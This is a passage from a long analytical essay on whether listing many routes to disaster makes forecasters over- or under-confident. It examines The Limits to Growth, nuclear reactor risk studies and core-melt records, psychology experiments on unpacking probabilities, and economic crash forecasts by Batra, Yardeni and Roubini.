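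Some of the book's supporters have changed their account of the danger. Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote the book, said in 2000 that fossil fuels had turned out to be more plentiful than the standard run assumed, and that pollution, especially greenhouse gases, would stop growth instead. This was a fair change, since the book had counted pollution among the limits to growth from the beginning. In 2012 he used a different model to forecast that consumption would level off around mid-century and then decline without a collapse. Earth4All, a successor to World3 released in 2022 for the book's fiftieth anniversary, no longer concentrates on sharp declines. In its gloomier scenario, climate damage and social tension grow and well-being slowly falls, which is serious but much milder than the collapse that made the book famous.

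People still argue about growth itself. MacNeil thinks the Sussex group's optimism has left innovation research with too much faith in technical fixes. *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom* (2026), a post by eoinaldo, takes the other side. It responds to a newspaper article, signed by economists including Thomas Piketty and Joseph Stiglitz, that called growth a doomed strategy, and it cites two other economists, Philippe Aghion and Simon Johnson, who believe that Europe suffers from too little innovation. The two sides disagree mainly about what rich countries should do now, and comparing World3's curves with the past won't settle that.

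### The four questions

None of the routes has yet ended the growth of population or industry. The 1992 dates for food and industrial output have passed without the predicted declines, and the adjusted model's deadline is 2030. Global warming is the closest pollution has come to doing what the team feared, but it has not stopped growth or raised the world's death rate.

The routes to collapse shared a premise with two parts. Unusually, *The Limits to Growth* stated the first part, that every collapse followed from letting population and industry grow until something stopped them. It did not treat the second, that technology improves in single steps, as something to test. If technology improves steadily instead, the limits on land and materials recede together, and collapse by either route is no more likely than the failure of that improvement.

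The team gave no numerical probabilities, but they called collapse the "most probable result" of carrying on as before and said growth was certain to end. They did not formally add up the routes, though the series of runs had much the same effect. Russell and Ehrlich had been certain before they listed any routes, whereas the team's confidence came largely from the list, because each new run that ended badly seemed to confirm the ones before it. Of the forecasts since 1945 considered so far, this is the clearest case in which listing many routes to disaster made the forecasters too sure.

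*The Limits to Growth* deliberately left out wars and epidemics, on the assumption that they could only bring the end sooner. It also left out most of the ways people respond to scarcity before it becomes a crisis. It asked of every new technology which limit the growing system would meet next, and this question took the place of an "any other way" entry. The question is useful to a planner, but in a forecast it makes the list endless, because another problem is always expected however many are solved.

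## Counting the ways to fail: reactor studies and judgement experiments, 1973 to 2005

Unlike Russell, Ehrlich or the *Limits to Growth* team, nuclear engineers give each route to disaster on their lists a probability and add up the results, so anyone can compare their total with the accidents that follow. In the same years, psychologists began giving people lists of possibilities in experiments, on subjects from bags of marbles to the future of Canada. The engineers' total was probably too low. In the experiments, some totals were too low and others far too high, depending mostly on what people had to do with the list.

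### How the reactor study added up its routes

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down. If the cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts and may release radioactive material. For years nobody had a sound way to estimate how likely such a core melt was. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that in 1957 the US government relied on a poll of experts. The resulting estimate for a large release was around one in a million per reactor per year, given with the admission that nobody knew the real figure.

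General Electric reached the same number in 1966 by multiplication. It argued that a catastrophe required three major subsystems to fail and that each would fail about once in a hundred years, so the chance was 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million (Raju 2014, *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*). This is correct only if the three fail independently. Suppose a pump and its backup each fail to start one time in a hundred. Both fail one time in 10,000 if the failures are independent. But if a flood stops both pumps one time in a thousand, the chance of losing both is about eleven times as high, almost entirely because of the flood.

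When one cause disables several safeguards, engineers call it a common-cause failure. If disaster requires every safeguard to fail, a shared cause makes disaster more likely. A premise shared by several routes to disaster has the opposite effect, lowering the correct total probability.

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a much larger study under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. About sixty people worked on it for three years, and it cost about four million dollars. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor regulation in 1975, published the results that October as the *Reactor Safety Study*. Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram.

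An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system, which either works or fails. Every path that ends in a core melt is a route. A fault tree takes the failure of one of those systems and traces it back to the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes that could cause it. No emergency cooling system had failed in a real accident, but the team had data on pumps and valves, and could use it to estimate how likely a whole system was to fail.

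The probability of one route is the yearly rate of the initial fault multiplied by the chance that each safety system then fails. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) and the emergency cooling fails one time in a hundred, that route leads to a melt once in 100,000 reactor-years. Five such routes would give a total of one in 20,000. Rasmussen's team reached the same total per reactor per year, though its diagrams had thousands of routes. For the hundred reactors that the country expected to have by about 1980, that meant a one in 200 chance of a melt each year.

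The team estimated that its accident probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five. For a core melt, this would mean a probability between one in 100,000 and one in 4,000. In a summary for the public, it calculated that an accident killing a thousand people at any of a hundred reactors was about as likely as a meteorite killing that many in an American town.

The same summary said that nobody could prove the list was complete, but that the team's systematic search was unlikely to have missed anything that would change the overall risk much.

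### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

Critics attacked the study so strongly that in 1977 the NRC asked seven specialists, including past critics and defenders, to review it under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but not how Rasmussen's team had carried it out. They could not tell whether the figure for a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the range around it was too narrow. Data on many parts were thin, some statistics were wrong, and the treatment of common-cause failures was inadequate. The reviewers also doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study had concluded. They wrote that no such diagram can ever be complete, so an analyst can only try to show that the missing routes add little risk.

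Other faults had probably made the figure too high. The team had often chosen cautious values, as regulators do, and given little credit to people's ability to improvise. In March 1975 a worker's candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that burned through the cables of many safety systems at once. This was a clear case of common-cause failure, yet the operators found another way to keep the fuel cool.

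One of the seven, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could show with much confidence that a core melt was far less likely than the upper limit already set by operating experience. Large commercial reactors had then run for about 300 reactor-years without a melt, which ruled out only rates above roughly one melt per hundred reactor-years.

In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement in which the commission accepted these findings. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the public summary and said it did not regard the figure for overall risk as reliable.

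Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Very little radiation reached the public. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), an article by the commission's historian, points out that Rasmussen's team had named small losses of coolant and operator error as important contributors to the risk of a melt. Six months before the accident, Lewis's group had complained that the NRC was paying too little attention to both. The accident revived the method, and by 1982 the NRC was using it to review designs and set inspection priorities.

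The list was useful, whatever the merits of the total. It showed that the largest single contributor to the risk in one kind of reactor was a valve problem, which engineers then dealt with. This makes the total harder to check, because a study that leads people to repair the weakest parts should overestimate the risk that remains.

### Counting the core melts

Several researchers have since compared such predictions with the accidents. They disagree about which accidents to include.

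| Source | Core melts | Reactor-years | One melt per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen's team, predicted in 1975 | | | 20,000 reactor-years |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 3,700 |
| Raju, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 2,541 |
| Raju, with Fukushima as three | 8 | 15,247 | 1,906 |
| Visualizing Energy | 10 | 19,000 | 1,900 |

Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, counted only reactors that generate electricity. Their four accidents are one near Dumfries in Scotland in 1967, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where a tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors. Raju leaves out Dumfries but includes two partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* also counts accidents at experimental reactors,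 so its rate is probably too high for ordinary power stations.

Even the most lenient of these counts is far above the prediction. At one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, Rose and Sweeting's 14,766 reactor-years should have produced 0.7 core melts, and the chance of four or more was under 1%. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger made a similar comparison in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012). They used a higher predicted rate, one per 10,000 reactor-years, and still found three to five melts where they expected about one, but they warned that statistics on so few events are unreliable.

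Defenders of the 1975 study have a good argument for leaving some reactors out of the count. Rasmussen's team studied American reactors cooled by ordinary water. Chernobyl had a graphite core and no Western-style containment building, and its operators had switched off safety systems for a test. The Dumfries reactor was cooled by gas. Excluding these two leaves only Three Mile Island and Fukushima in perhaps 10,000 reactor-years by 2011, or one melt per 5,000 reactor-years. For the United States alone, Rose and Sweeting counted one melt in 3,731 reactor-years. At the predicted rate, there was a 17% chance of at least one melt over that period, so the American record is only weak evidence against the study.

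Defenders can also point to the study's stated range. A factor of five allows for a rate as high as one in 4,000, so the range overlaps with Rose and Sweeting's, which runs from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548. Power reactors have also run for about 6,500 reactor-years since 2011 without another core melt. Adding those years lowers Rose and Sweeting's rate to about one in 5,300, which is within the study's range.

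Soon after the Lewis review, the consulting firm Science Applications, Inc. offered a stronger defence. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study could have understated the risk by a factor of four at most, and had most likely overstated it by a factor of twelve. If the factor of twelve was right, the true rate would be one melt in 240,000 reactor-years, and the chance of at least one in those 3,731 American reactor-years would have been under 2%. The firm also agreed with Lewis that the stated range was too narrow, and this point was better supported. Lewis said in a television interview, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that he thought Rasmussen agreed too.

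Reactors have become safer, though researchers disagree about how much. Rose and Sweeting estimate that the rate of all known incidents fell from about 10 per 1,000 reactor-years in 1963 to 4 in 2010. SGR's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* reports a large drop after Chernobyl and little change since. Sornette and colleagues also found that the rate of incidents fell after Chernobyl, by about 70%, but that each incident was as likely as before to become very costly.

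The central figure of 1975 was therefore probably too low, perhaps by a factor of three to five, with the true value near the edge of the stated range or just beyond it. This error is far smaller than Snow's or Ehrlich's, and we can measure it only because Rasmussen's team defined the endpoint and gave a number.

A missing route was not the main reason for the error. Three Mile Island followed a route on the list. Fukushima shows the weakness that Lewis's group had found in the treatment of common causes. The tsunami disabled twelve of the plant's thirteen backup diesel generators at once. Raju calculates that if each generator independently had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing twelve in the same year would be about one in a hundred billion. Sornette and colleagues add that these studies usually treat each reactor as if it were alone on its site, assume that its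 staff take safety seriously, and handle poorly the way one failure can set off another.

Manufacturers have since published much lower estimates for new designs. Areva gave its European reactor a core-melt rate of 7.08 in ten million per year, and the former head of India's atomic energy commission put the chance of an accident there at "1-in-infinity". Raju argues that the record rules out such low rates even if safety has improved a great deal. His calculation relies on older reactors, so it cannot settle how safe a new one will be, but an error of a few parts in a million in estimating the risk from floods or fires would be several times larger than Areva's figure.

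### "At least one" and the missing branch

Rasmussen's team calculated the total probability of an accident across the different routes. Most people who hear that a disaster could happen in several ways judge its likelihood by impression, and the early experiments suggested that they would underestimate it.

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, offered people bets on drawing marbles from a bag, with each marble put back before the next draw. They could bet on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red (a 50% chance), red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red (48%), or red at least once in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red (52%). Most preferred seven in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to "at least one", which is the reverse of the order of their chances of winning.

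The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, explained this by anchoring, the habit of starting from a number and adjusting too little. People who start from 90% guess too high for seven in a row, and those who start from 10% guess too low for "at least one". Tversky and Kahneman predicted that people would likewise underestimate the risk of failure in systems such as a nuclear reactor, which will malfunction if any essential part fails. Because the true chances in the bets were only two points apart, the bets show the direction of the mistake but not its size.

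In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a tree diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, and asked how many of every hundred such failures would come from each branch. Some people saw the full tree, which had six named branches and one for "all other problems". Others saw a tree with three of the named branches missing, so their estimate for "all other problems" should have included the missing branches' share.

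| Branches missing from the tree | People | Given to "all other problems" | Correct share, by the first group's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 8% | 8% |
| Starter, ignition, mischief | 29 | 14% | 47% |
| Battery, fuel, other engine faults | 26 | 23% | 61% |

When the diagram left out the battery, people mostly failed to allow for it, though it is one of the first things a driver would check. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake. Ten years later, Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo found it again among hospitality managers judging why restaurants fail.

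The result is a warning to anyone who relies on a residual category, such as "any other way", to cover what a list leaves out. But the experiment does not show that people with a short list underestimate the total danger. The car had already failed to start, so the total was fixed at 100% and the missing share went to the remaining branches. In a forecast of whether the car will start tomorrow, the total is not fixed, so the missing share may be left out of it.

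Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch into two raised the combined share people assigned to it. They gave this finding less attention, but it matters more for a forecaster who lists many routes to disaster.

### Support theory

Sixteen years later Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) built a general account of such effects in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people do not attach probabilities to events but to descriptions of events. Each description A calls to mind some amount of evidence, its support s(A), and the judged probability that A rather than B is true is

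P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Naming the parts of A reminds people of evidence they would have overlooked, and makes each part more prominent. So if A consists of A₁ and A₂,

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

and the judged probability of A tends to rise when a question names its parts.

People can judge the chance of disaster differently depending on how the question is put, even when the evidence is the same. Suppose the word "disaster" brings to mind 2 units of support and "no disaster" 8. The judged chance of disaster is then 2/10, or 20%. If the question names four routes to disaster, with 1 unit of support each, the judged chance rises to 4/12, or 33%. If people instead judge each route separately against "anything else", which has 8 units of support, each route gets 1/9, or 11%, and the four add up to 44%.

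Tversky and Koehler tested the theory by asking 120 Stanford students how likely it was that a person chosen at random from those who die in the United States each year had died of a given cause.

| Question | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Natural causes, as one category | 58% |
| Heart disease + cancer + other natural causes, judged separately | 22% + 18% + 33% = 73% |
| Unnatural causes, as one category | 32% |
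| Accident + homicide + other unnatural causes, judged separately | 32% + 10% + 11% = 53% |

Finer divisions raised the totals further. Experts showed the effect too. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a patient to 52 doctors and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four possible outcomes, ranging from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average answers added up to 164%.

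Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky (1997) revised the theory in *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring*. They separated two effects that the original had combined. Naming the parts within a single question usually raises the answer somewhat. Asking about each part separately and adding the answers usually raises it more:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

In the example with four routes, a single question that names them all would therefore produce an answer between 20% and 33%. Estimating each route separately and adding the figures inflates the total more.

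Later experiments found exceptions. The theory implies that when there are only two possibilities, the probabilities people give them add up to 100%. Laura Macchi, Daniel Osherson and David Krantz (1999) found that on obscure questions, such as which of two liquids freezes at the higher temperature, the probabilities added up to less than 100%. Neither possibility brought much evidence to mind, so people rated both as unlikely.

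Steven Sloman and colleagues reported a more important exception in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (2004). They asked some people how likely a death was to be from disease, and others how likely it was to be from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease". The two descriptions cover the same deaths, but the longer one got lower estimates. Naming typical examples, such as heart disease and cancer, made little difference. People who read "disease" seem to think of heart attacks anyway, so naming those adds nothing, while naming cirrhosis draws their attention to something rare.

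Joseph Redden and Shane Frederick (2011) found that more detail could lower estimates even in games of chance, where the odds are plain. The claim that unpacking an event always raises its estimated probability has therefore failed. The finding that separate judgements of the parts usually add up to more than a judgement of the whole has held up much better.

### Dividing the possibilities

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) offered a simpler explanation in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. They argued that people dividing 100% among several possibilities start by giving each an equal share, then adjust towards what they believe, but not far enough. Their answers therefore depend on how the possibilities are grouped, which researchers call partition dependence.

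Someone might believe that a disaster has a 10% chance, but start by giving each outcome an equal probability and move only three-quarters of the way from there to 10%.

| Possibilities on the form | Equal-shares starting point for disaster | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster; no disaster | 50% | 20% |
| Six routes to disaster; no disaster | 86% | 29% |
| Disaster; six ways of avoiding it | 14% | 11% |

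Whoever writes the form can thus raise or lower the answer without adding any information. Fox and Clemen found the effect in five studies, both for separate events and quantities that people divided into ranges. It was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but it persisted even among leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes designing such forms.

Partition dependence also partly explains the car result. An equal share is 14% with seven branches and 25% with four. People who saw the shorter trees raised "all other problems" from 8% to 14% or 23%, which is roughly what one would expect if the number of branches influenced them more than the missing branches did.

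The effect persists when money is at stake. Ulrich Sonnemann, Colin Camerer and colleagues (2013) found it in betting markets they set up on basketball and World Cup football, where people traded for several weeks. They also found signs of it in horse racing and in markets on economic statistics.

### Foreign-policy experts on Cuba and Canada

Specialists may not think about war the way students guess about causes of death. For *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked foreign policy experts to look back on the Cuban missile crisis and judge, for successive dates, how likely a peaceful ending had become and how likely a more violent ending still was. The two probabilities for any given date have to add up to 100%.

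Some experts judged the probability of all the violent endings together. Others had to judge them in parts, for example fighting that stayed in the Caribbean and fighting that spread, or conventional and nuclear war. The more finely the experts divided the violent endings, the higher the total probability they gave them. Their probabilities for peace did not fall enough to offset this, so the probabilities of peace and violence added up to more than 100%.

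Tetlock and Lebow also compared experts' styles of thinking. Experts who liked firm explanations tended to dismiss near misses that contradicted their theories. If they believed that nuclear deterrence kept the peace, they doubted that a different decision or accident could have led to war. Experts who were more comfortable with ambiguity took such possibilities seriously, and unpacking raised their probability estimates most.

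If the figures add up to more than 100%, at least one is too high, but the sum does not show which. Nobody knows how likely war was in October 1962. Experts who knew the crisis had ended peacefully may have underestimated the danger at first, as people often do in hindsight, and thinking through the violent endings may have partly corrected this. It is clear only that some of the increase came from how the experimenters divided the question, since two groups with the same knowledge gave different answers.

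Forecasts allow a better test because they can eventually be checked against events. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock described an exercise on the futures of Canada and the Japanese economy. *Mind Wide Open*, a post by the economist Bryan Caplan, gives the main results. Tetlock borrowed the method from consultants who help companies imagine a range of futures and the chain of events that might lead to each. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to roughly 100%. Afterwards, they rated every outcome as more likely, and their probabilities for Canada added up to 158% on average.

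The experts had also raised the probabilities of things that did not happen, so their forecasts became less accurate. Tetlock divides forecasters into "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many smaller ones. Foxes usually forecast better. In this exercise, however, foxes judging their own specialism went furthest wrong. They knew enough to make a story about Alberta or the Maritime provinces convincing, and were open-minded enough to believe it. Hedgehogs dismissed most of the stories, so their forecasts suffered less.

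The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than the 158% total. Canada did not break up, but in October 1995 Quebec rejected independence by only 50.6% to 49.4%. If about one voter in a hundred had switched sides, the open-minded specialists' forecasts might have looked accurate. The 158% total would still have been an error, because only one of the outcomes can happen and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%.

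*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014), a later study by Tetlock's group, suggests a way to limit the damage. The researchers trained some volunteers to imagine more possible futures and warned them against probabilities that add up to more than 100%. In the first year, these volunteers forecast somewhat better than untrained volunteers, so imagining scenarios does not always make forecasts worse. The harm in the Canada exercise probably came from judging one vivid story after another without checking what the probabilities added up to.

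### When a list raises the total and when it lowers it

These experiments seem to conflict because they set people different tasks.

| What people do | Usual result |
|---|---|
| See the probability of each route, then guess the chance of at least one | Too low |
| Share out 100% among the causes of a failure that has happened | Unlisted causes get too little |
| Judge each route separately, then add | Higher than a single judgement of the whole |
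| Judge the whole after reading a list of likely routes | The same or somewhat higher |
| Judge the whole after reading a list of unlikely routes | Often lower |

Judging causes separately can raise the total estimate, which may make it more or less accurate. About 93% of American deaths in the early 1990s were from natural causes. When Tversky and Koehler's students judged those causes separately, their total rose from 58% to 73%, which was closer to the truth. For unnatural causes, it rose from 32% to 53%, although the true figure was about 7%. Listing causes therefore improves estimates when people have been overlooking a real danger, but exaggerates the danger when they were already worried enough.

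The two kinds of mistake can also partly cancel out. The forecaster who gives six independent routes a 10% chance each, instead of 3%, calculates a total of 47% instead of 17%. If they estimate the total roughly from their own figures, their answer will probably be too low for those figures, perhaps 25%. Calculating the total carefully makes the answer worse here, because it removes the error that was offsetting the inflated probabilities.

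Rasmussen's team took most of their probabilities from records of pumps and valves, so they had less room to inflate each route, and their errors came from failures with shared causes and from thin data. Forecasters of famine or nuclear war had few such records and relied more on scenarios, as Tetlock's experts did. This made the forecasters more prone to errors that raise the total probability, particularly if they judged each route separately.

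## Financial and general collapse, 1985 to 2023

Forecasts of financial disaster are easier to check than forecasts of famine or nuclear war, because recessions are common and governments publish figures for output and employment every few months. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research also rules on when each recession began and ended. Nobody does this for the collapse of civilisation, so people who bet on it have to find their own judge.

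### A depression in 1990

In 1985 Ravi Batra, an economist at Southern Methodist University, paid to publish a book on economic cycles. Simon & Schuster reissued it two years later as *The Great Depression of 1990*, and it became a best-seller. Batra expected a disaster at least as severe as the 1930s. Time's *From Boom to Doom* quotes his prediction that "it will occur in 1990 and plague the world through at least 1996." The Los Angeles Times' *Best Seller Sees 1990 Depression* reports that he was certain enough to give his condominium to a movement to prevent the depression. Lester Thurow, the MIT economist who had written the foreword, disagreed with the new title and asked the publisher to remove his name.

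Batra listed several parallels with the 1920s, which Publishers Weekly's review of *The Great Depression of 1990* gives as concentrated wealth, poor farmers, heavy speculation, vulnerable banks, protectionism and corruption. His case rested mostly on the first of these routes to a crash, concentrated wealth. The richest 1% of households owned about 35% of the country's assets, up from 21% in 1949. He argued that everyone else therefore had to borrow, which left the banks with bad loans, while the rich speculated. He based the date on a 60-year cycle, an idea he had developed from the teachings of an Indian guru, P. R. Sarkar.

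Armstrong (1988), in *Review of Ravi Batra, The Great Depression of 1990*, tested Batra's forecasting method against a checklist of good practice and gave it a score of zero. He predicted that Batra would become "rich and wrong". Batra's evidence for cycles was a graph of American money growth by decade, which covered only six cycles, one of them irregular. Armstrong suggested starting the decades in 1965 instead of 1960, or using another country, to see whether the pattern survived. He also noted that Batra had proposed a cure, including a heavy tax on the property of the rich, so Batra could claim credit whether or not the depression came.

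An American recession did begin in July 1990. It lasted eight months, output fell by about 1.4%, and unemployment rose from 5.2% to a peak of 7.8% in 1992. In the 1930s, output had fallen by more than a quarter and unemployment had reached about 25%. By 1996, the earliest year in which Batra expected the depression to end, the economy was in its fifth year of growth. He had the right year for a recession, but nine recessions had begun in the previous 45 years, so a year picked at random had about a one in five chance of being right.

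Batra's supporters say he was wrong only about the timing. In SMU's *Prophet of Boom (and Bust)*, the radio host Thom Hartmann suggests that foreign lending, particularly from China, postponed the depression until the crisis of 2008. It is hard to see what would have counted against the forecast if a delay of eighteen years does not.

### The year-2000 fault

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Edward Yardeni, chief economist at Deutsche Bank's American securities business, began studying the problem in 1997 and put the chance of a severe world recession at 30%. He had raised it to 60% by early 1998, according to American Banker's *Economist Warns of Recession from Year-2000 Bug*, and to 70% by that July.

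Yardeni described several ways the year-2000 computer problem could start a recession. Banks might refuse to lend to firms whose computers looked likely to fail, which could cause a slump even before 2000. Computers might stop working or, perhaps worse, keep running but produce wrong figures. In American Banker's *Deutsche Bank Economist Sees 70% Chance Year-2000 Glitch Will Cause* (1998), Yardeni says American output could fall by 5% over one to two years. The government's year-2000 coordinator, John Koskinen, said the consensus among economists was a loss of 0.2% or 0.3% and no recession, according to Everything Zoomer's *U.S. expert nixes Y2K recession*.

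All of Yardeni's routes to disaster depended on firms failing to repair their software in time, and most firms did repair it. His argument that disaster was likely because it could happen in many ways would have been doubtful even without those repairs. Investment Executive's *Economists are euphoric about prospects for 2000* quotes him as saying that supply chains "are only as strong as their weakest link". If a manufacturer has 1,000 suppliers and each has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 63%. But one failure usually doesn't stop production, because the manufacturer has parts in stock, knows another supplier or can wait a week.

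The new year passed with few serious failures. Yardeni was still forecasting a recession in early January, but later that month he admitted that he had been wrong. The American economy grew by about 4% in 2000, and unemployment fell to 3.8% that April, the lowest for thirty years. The mild recession of 2001 followed a collapse in technology shares. Firms had rushed to buy new computers before the deadline, and the drop in orders afterwards may have contributed a little.

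Yardeni had called for a worldwide crash programme of repairs, and companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on them, so he can argue more plausibly than Batra that his forecast was self-defeating. But countries such as Italy and South Korea prepared late, spent much less and still had few serious failures. Those countries, though, relied less on old software and could copy repairs that others had worked out. The repairs almost certainly prevented a great many faults, but it is much less clear that they prevented a recession.

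### A perfect storm for 2013

Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, became famous for predicting the financial crisis of 2008. In June 2011 he warned of a "perfect storm" in which American budget trouble, a slowdown in China, debt restructuring in Europe and stagnation in Japan would combine to hold back growth from 2013. He gave this a one in three chance, according to Goff in *Nouriel Roubini issues 'perfect storm' warning for stocks*.

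A one in three chance is high for four events together, unless they are closely linked. If they were independent, each would need a 76% chance, and at least one would be almost certain to happen, whereas events that always came together would each need only a one in three chance. Roubini thought the four were linked through trade and finance.

A year later, in a column that Gulf News published as *A global perfect storm as a cloud hangs over the Eurozone*, he dropped Japan and added other emerging markets and a possible war with Iran. He thought Greece was likely to leave the euro within months. He changed his argument in January 2013. In *The Economic Fundamentals of 2013*, Roubini (2013) conceded that all the risks were unlikely to occur together in their worst form, but wrote that "any one of them alone would be enough to stall the global economy" and cause a recession. In the same column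 he expected the world economy to grow by about 3%. He gave no probabilities for the five routes to recession, but if they were independent, each would need a chance below 13% for growth to be more likely than recession.

| Roubini's risk | What happened in 2013 |
|---|---|
| US tax rises, spending cuts and budget fights | All occurred, and the government partly shut down for 16 days, but the economy grew by about 2% and unemployment fell from 8.0% to 6.7% |
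| The euro crisis returns in the second half of the year | The recession ended in the spring, though unemployment stayed near 12% |
| A growing risk of a hard landing in China | The economy grew by nearly 8% |
| Slower growth in other emerging markets | Growth slowed in several |
| Conflict with Iran and dearer oil | Iran signed an interim nuclear agreement in November, and oil was slightly cheaper than in 2012 |

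World output grew by a little over 3%. Some of the risks did appear, but in forms too mild to cause a world recession, even when several came in the same year. "Recession" was probably never a clear endpoint here, since some economists at the International Monetary Fund had once used the word for any year of world growth below 3%, and Roubini expected growth of almost exactly 3% if nothing went badly wrong.

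His routes to disaster also shared a premise he had set out in 2012, that governments and central banks were running out of ways to respond, so a shock anywhere would do more damage than in 2008. A few weeks after he wrote this, Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Borrowing costs in Spain and Italy fell, and Greece stayed in the eurozone.

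Roubini kept revising his list of risks. By April 2013 he thought China might have its hard landing by late 2014 (Roubini, 2013, *A risky outlook for the global economy*). In March 2014 he published a new set of risks because many of the earlier ones had receded. An adviser to investors has good reason to update such a list, but doing so means always warning of some future disaster.

### The recession that everyone expected

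In October 2022 American inflation was close to 8%, and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates faster than at any time since the early 1980s. Economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal* put the chance of a US recession in the next twelve months at 63% on average. Bloomberg's economists ran a model based on thirteen economic and financial indicators, and it gave 100%.

There was no recession. The economy grew by nearly 3% in 2023, employers added more than two million jobs, unemployment stayed below 4% all year, and inflation fell to a little over 3%. Many forecasters had assumed that inflation could not fall so far unless a lot of people lost their jobs. Many of the thirteen indicators were responding to the same rise in prices and interest rates, so the thirteen were not independent reasons to expect a recession.

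### The crisis that came

On 5 February 2008, *The Rising Risk of a Systemic Financial Meltdown* (Roubini, 2008) described how a financial crisis might unfold in twelve steps. Roubini had been predicting a recession since 2006 and, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, was the only pessimist on a panel of five at the January 2007 Davos meeting.

Each loss in his sequence of steps led to others. House prices would fall by 20% to 30%, leaving millions of owners owing more than their homes were worth. Losses would spread from the riskiest mortgages to ordinary ones, then to credit cards and car loans. The companies that insured bonds would lose their high credit ratings, which would force banks to write down the bonds they held. A large bank might fail, and so might one or two of the big investment banks, which, unlike ordinary banks, could not borrow from the central bank in an emergency.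 Investors would sell whatever they could, which would push prices down further and cause more losses. He expected the recession to last between four and six quarters and total losses to exceed a trillion dollars, according to the extracts in Naked Capitalism's *Nouriel Roubini’s Doomsday Scenario* (2008).

Most of this happened within fourteen months. American house prices fell by about 27%. The investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008. According to InvestmentNews' *Nouriel Roubini* (2008), Roubini said the collapse fitted his twelve steps. The two largest bond insurers lost their top ratings in June. Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September, and Washington Mutual became the largest American bank ever to fail. The recession lasted six quarters, output fell by about 4%, and unemployment doubled to 10%.

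Roubini's main error was to understate the crisis. He called his scenario the worst in a quarter of a century, and it turned out to be the worst since the 1930s. He also thought central banks could not directly rescue investment banks, but the Federal Reserve began lending to them in March 2008. The process he described had already started when he wrote. House prices were falling, and he believed the recession had begun in December. That makes the forecast less remarkable than one made in 2005 would have been, though most economists in February 2008 could see the same facts.

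Roubini gave no number, calling the probability "rising and significant". If each of the twelve steps had an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all twelve would be 7%. At 95% each, it would be 54%. The result is very sensitive to the probability given to each step. It also has limited relevance, because the crisis did not need every step. Lehman would still have failed if commercial property had held up. Roubini had also explained how each step made the next more likely.

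One reader of Naked Capitalism took comfort that being right once does not guarantee being right twice. The twelve steps forecast largely held up anyway, but the same doubt would have been justified about the perfect storm forecast.

### How often economists see a recession coming

The panel at Davos was typical. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani, 2018) compared forecasts with results in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. The average private forecaster had predicted only five of the 153 recessions by April of the year before. Forecasters generally realised that something was wrong as a recession approached, but did not see how deep it would be until the recession year was almost over. Official forecasters did no better than private ones.

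This record is better than it sounds, because recessions are uncommon. Those 153 recessions amount to roughly one year in ten for each country. An economist who thinks there is a 25% chance of recession next year should still forecast growth, because growth is more likely, but the study would count that forecast as a miss if the recession came. A forecast of growth also doesn't show how likely the economist thinks a recession is, which is a reason to ask for probabilities. The slow revisions, even after a recession had begun, are harder to excuse.

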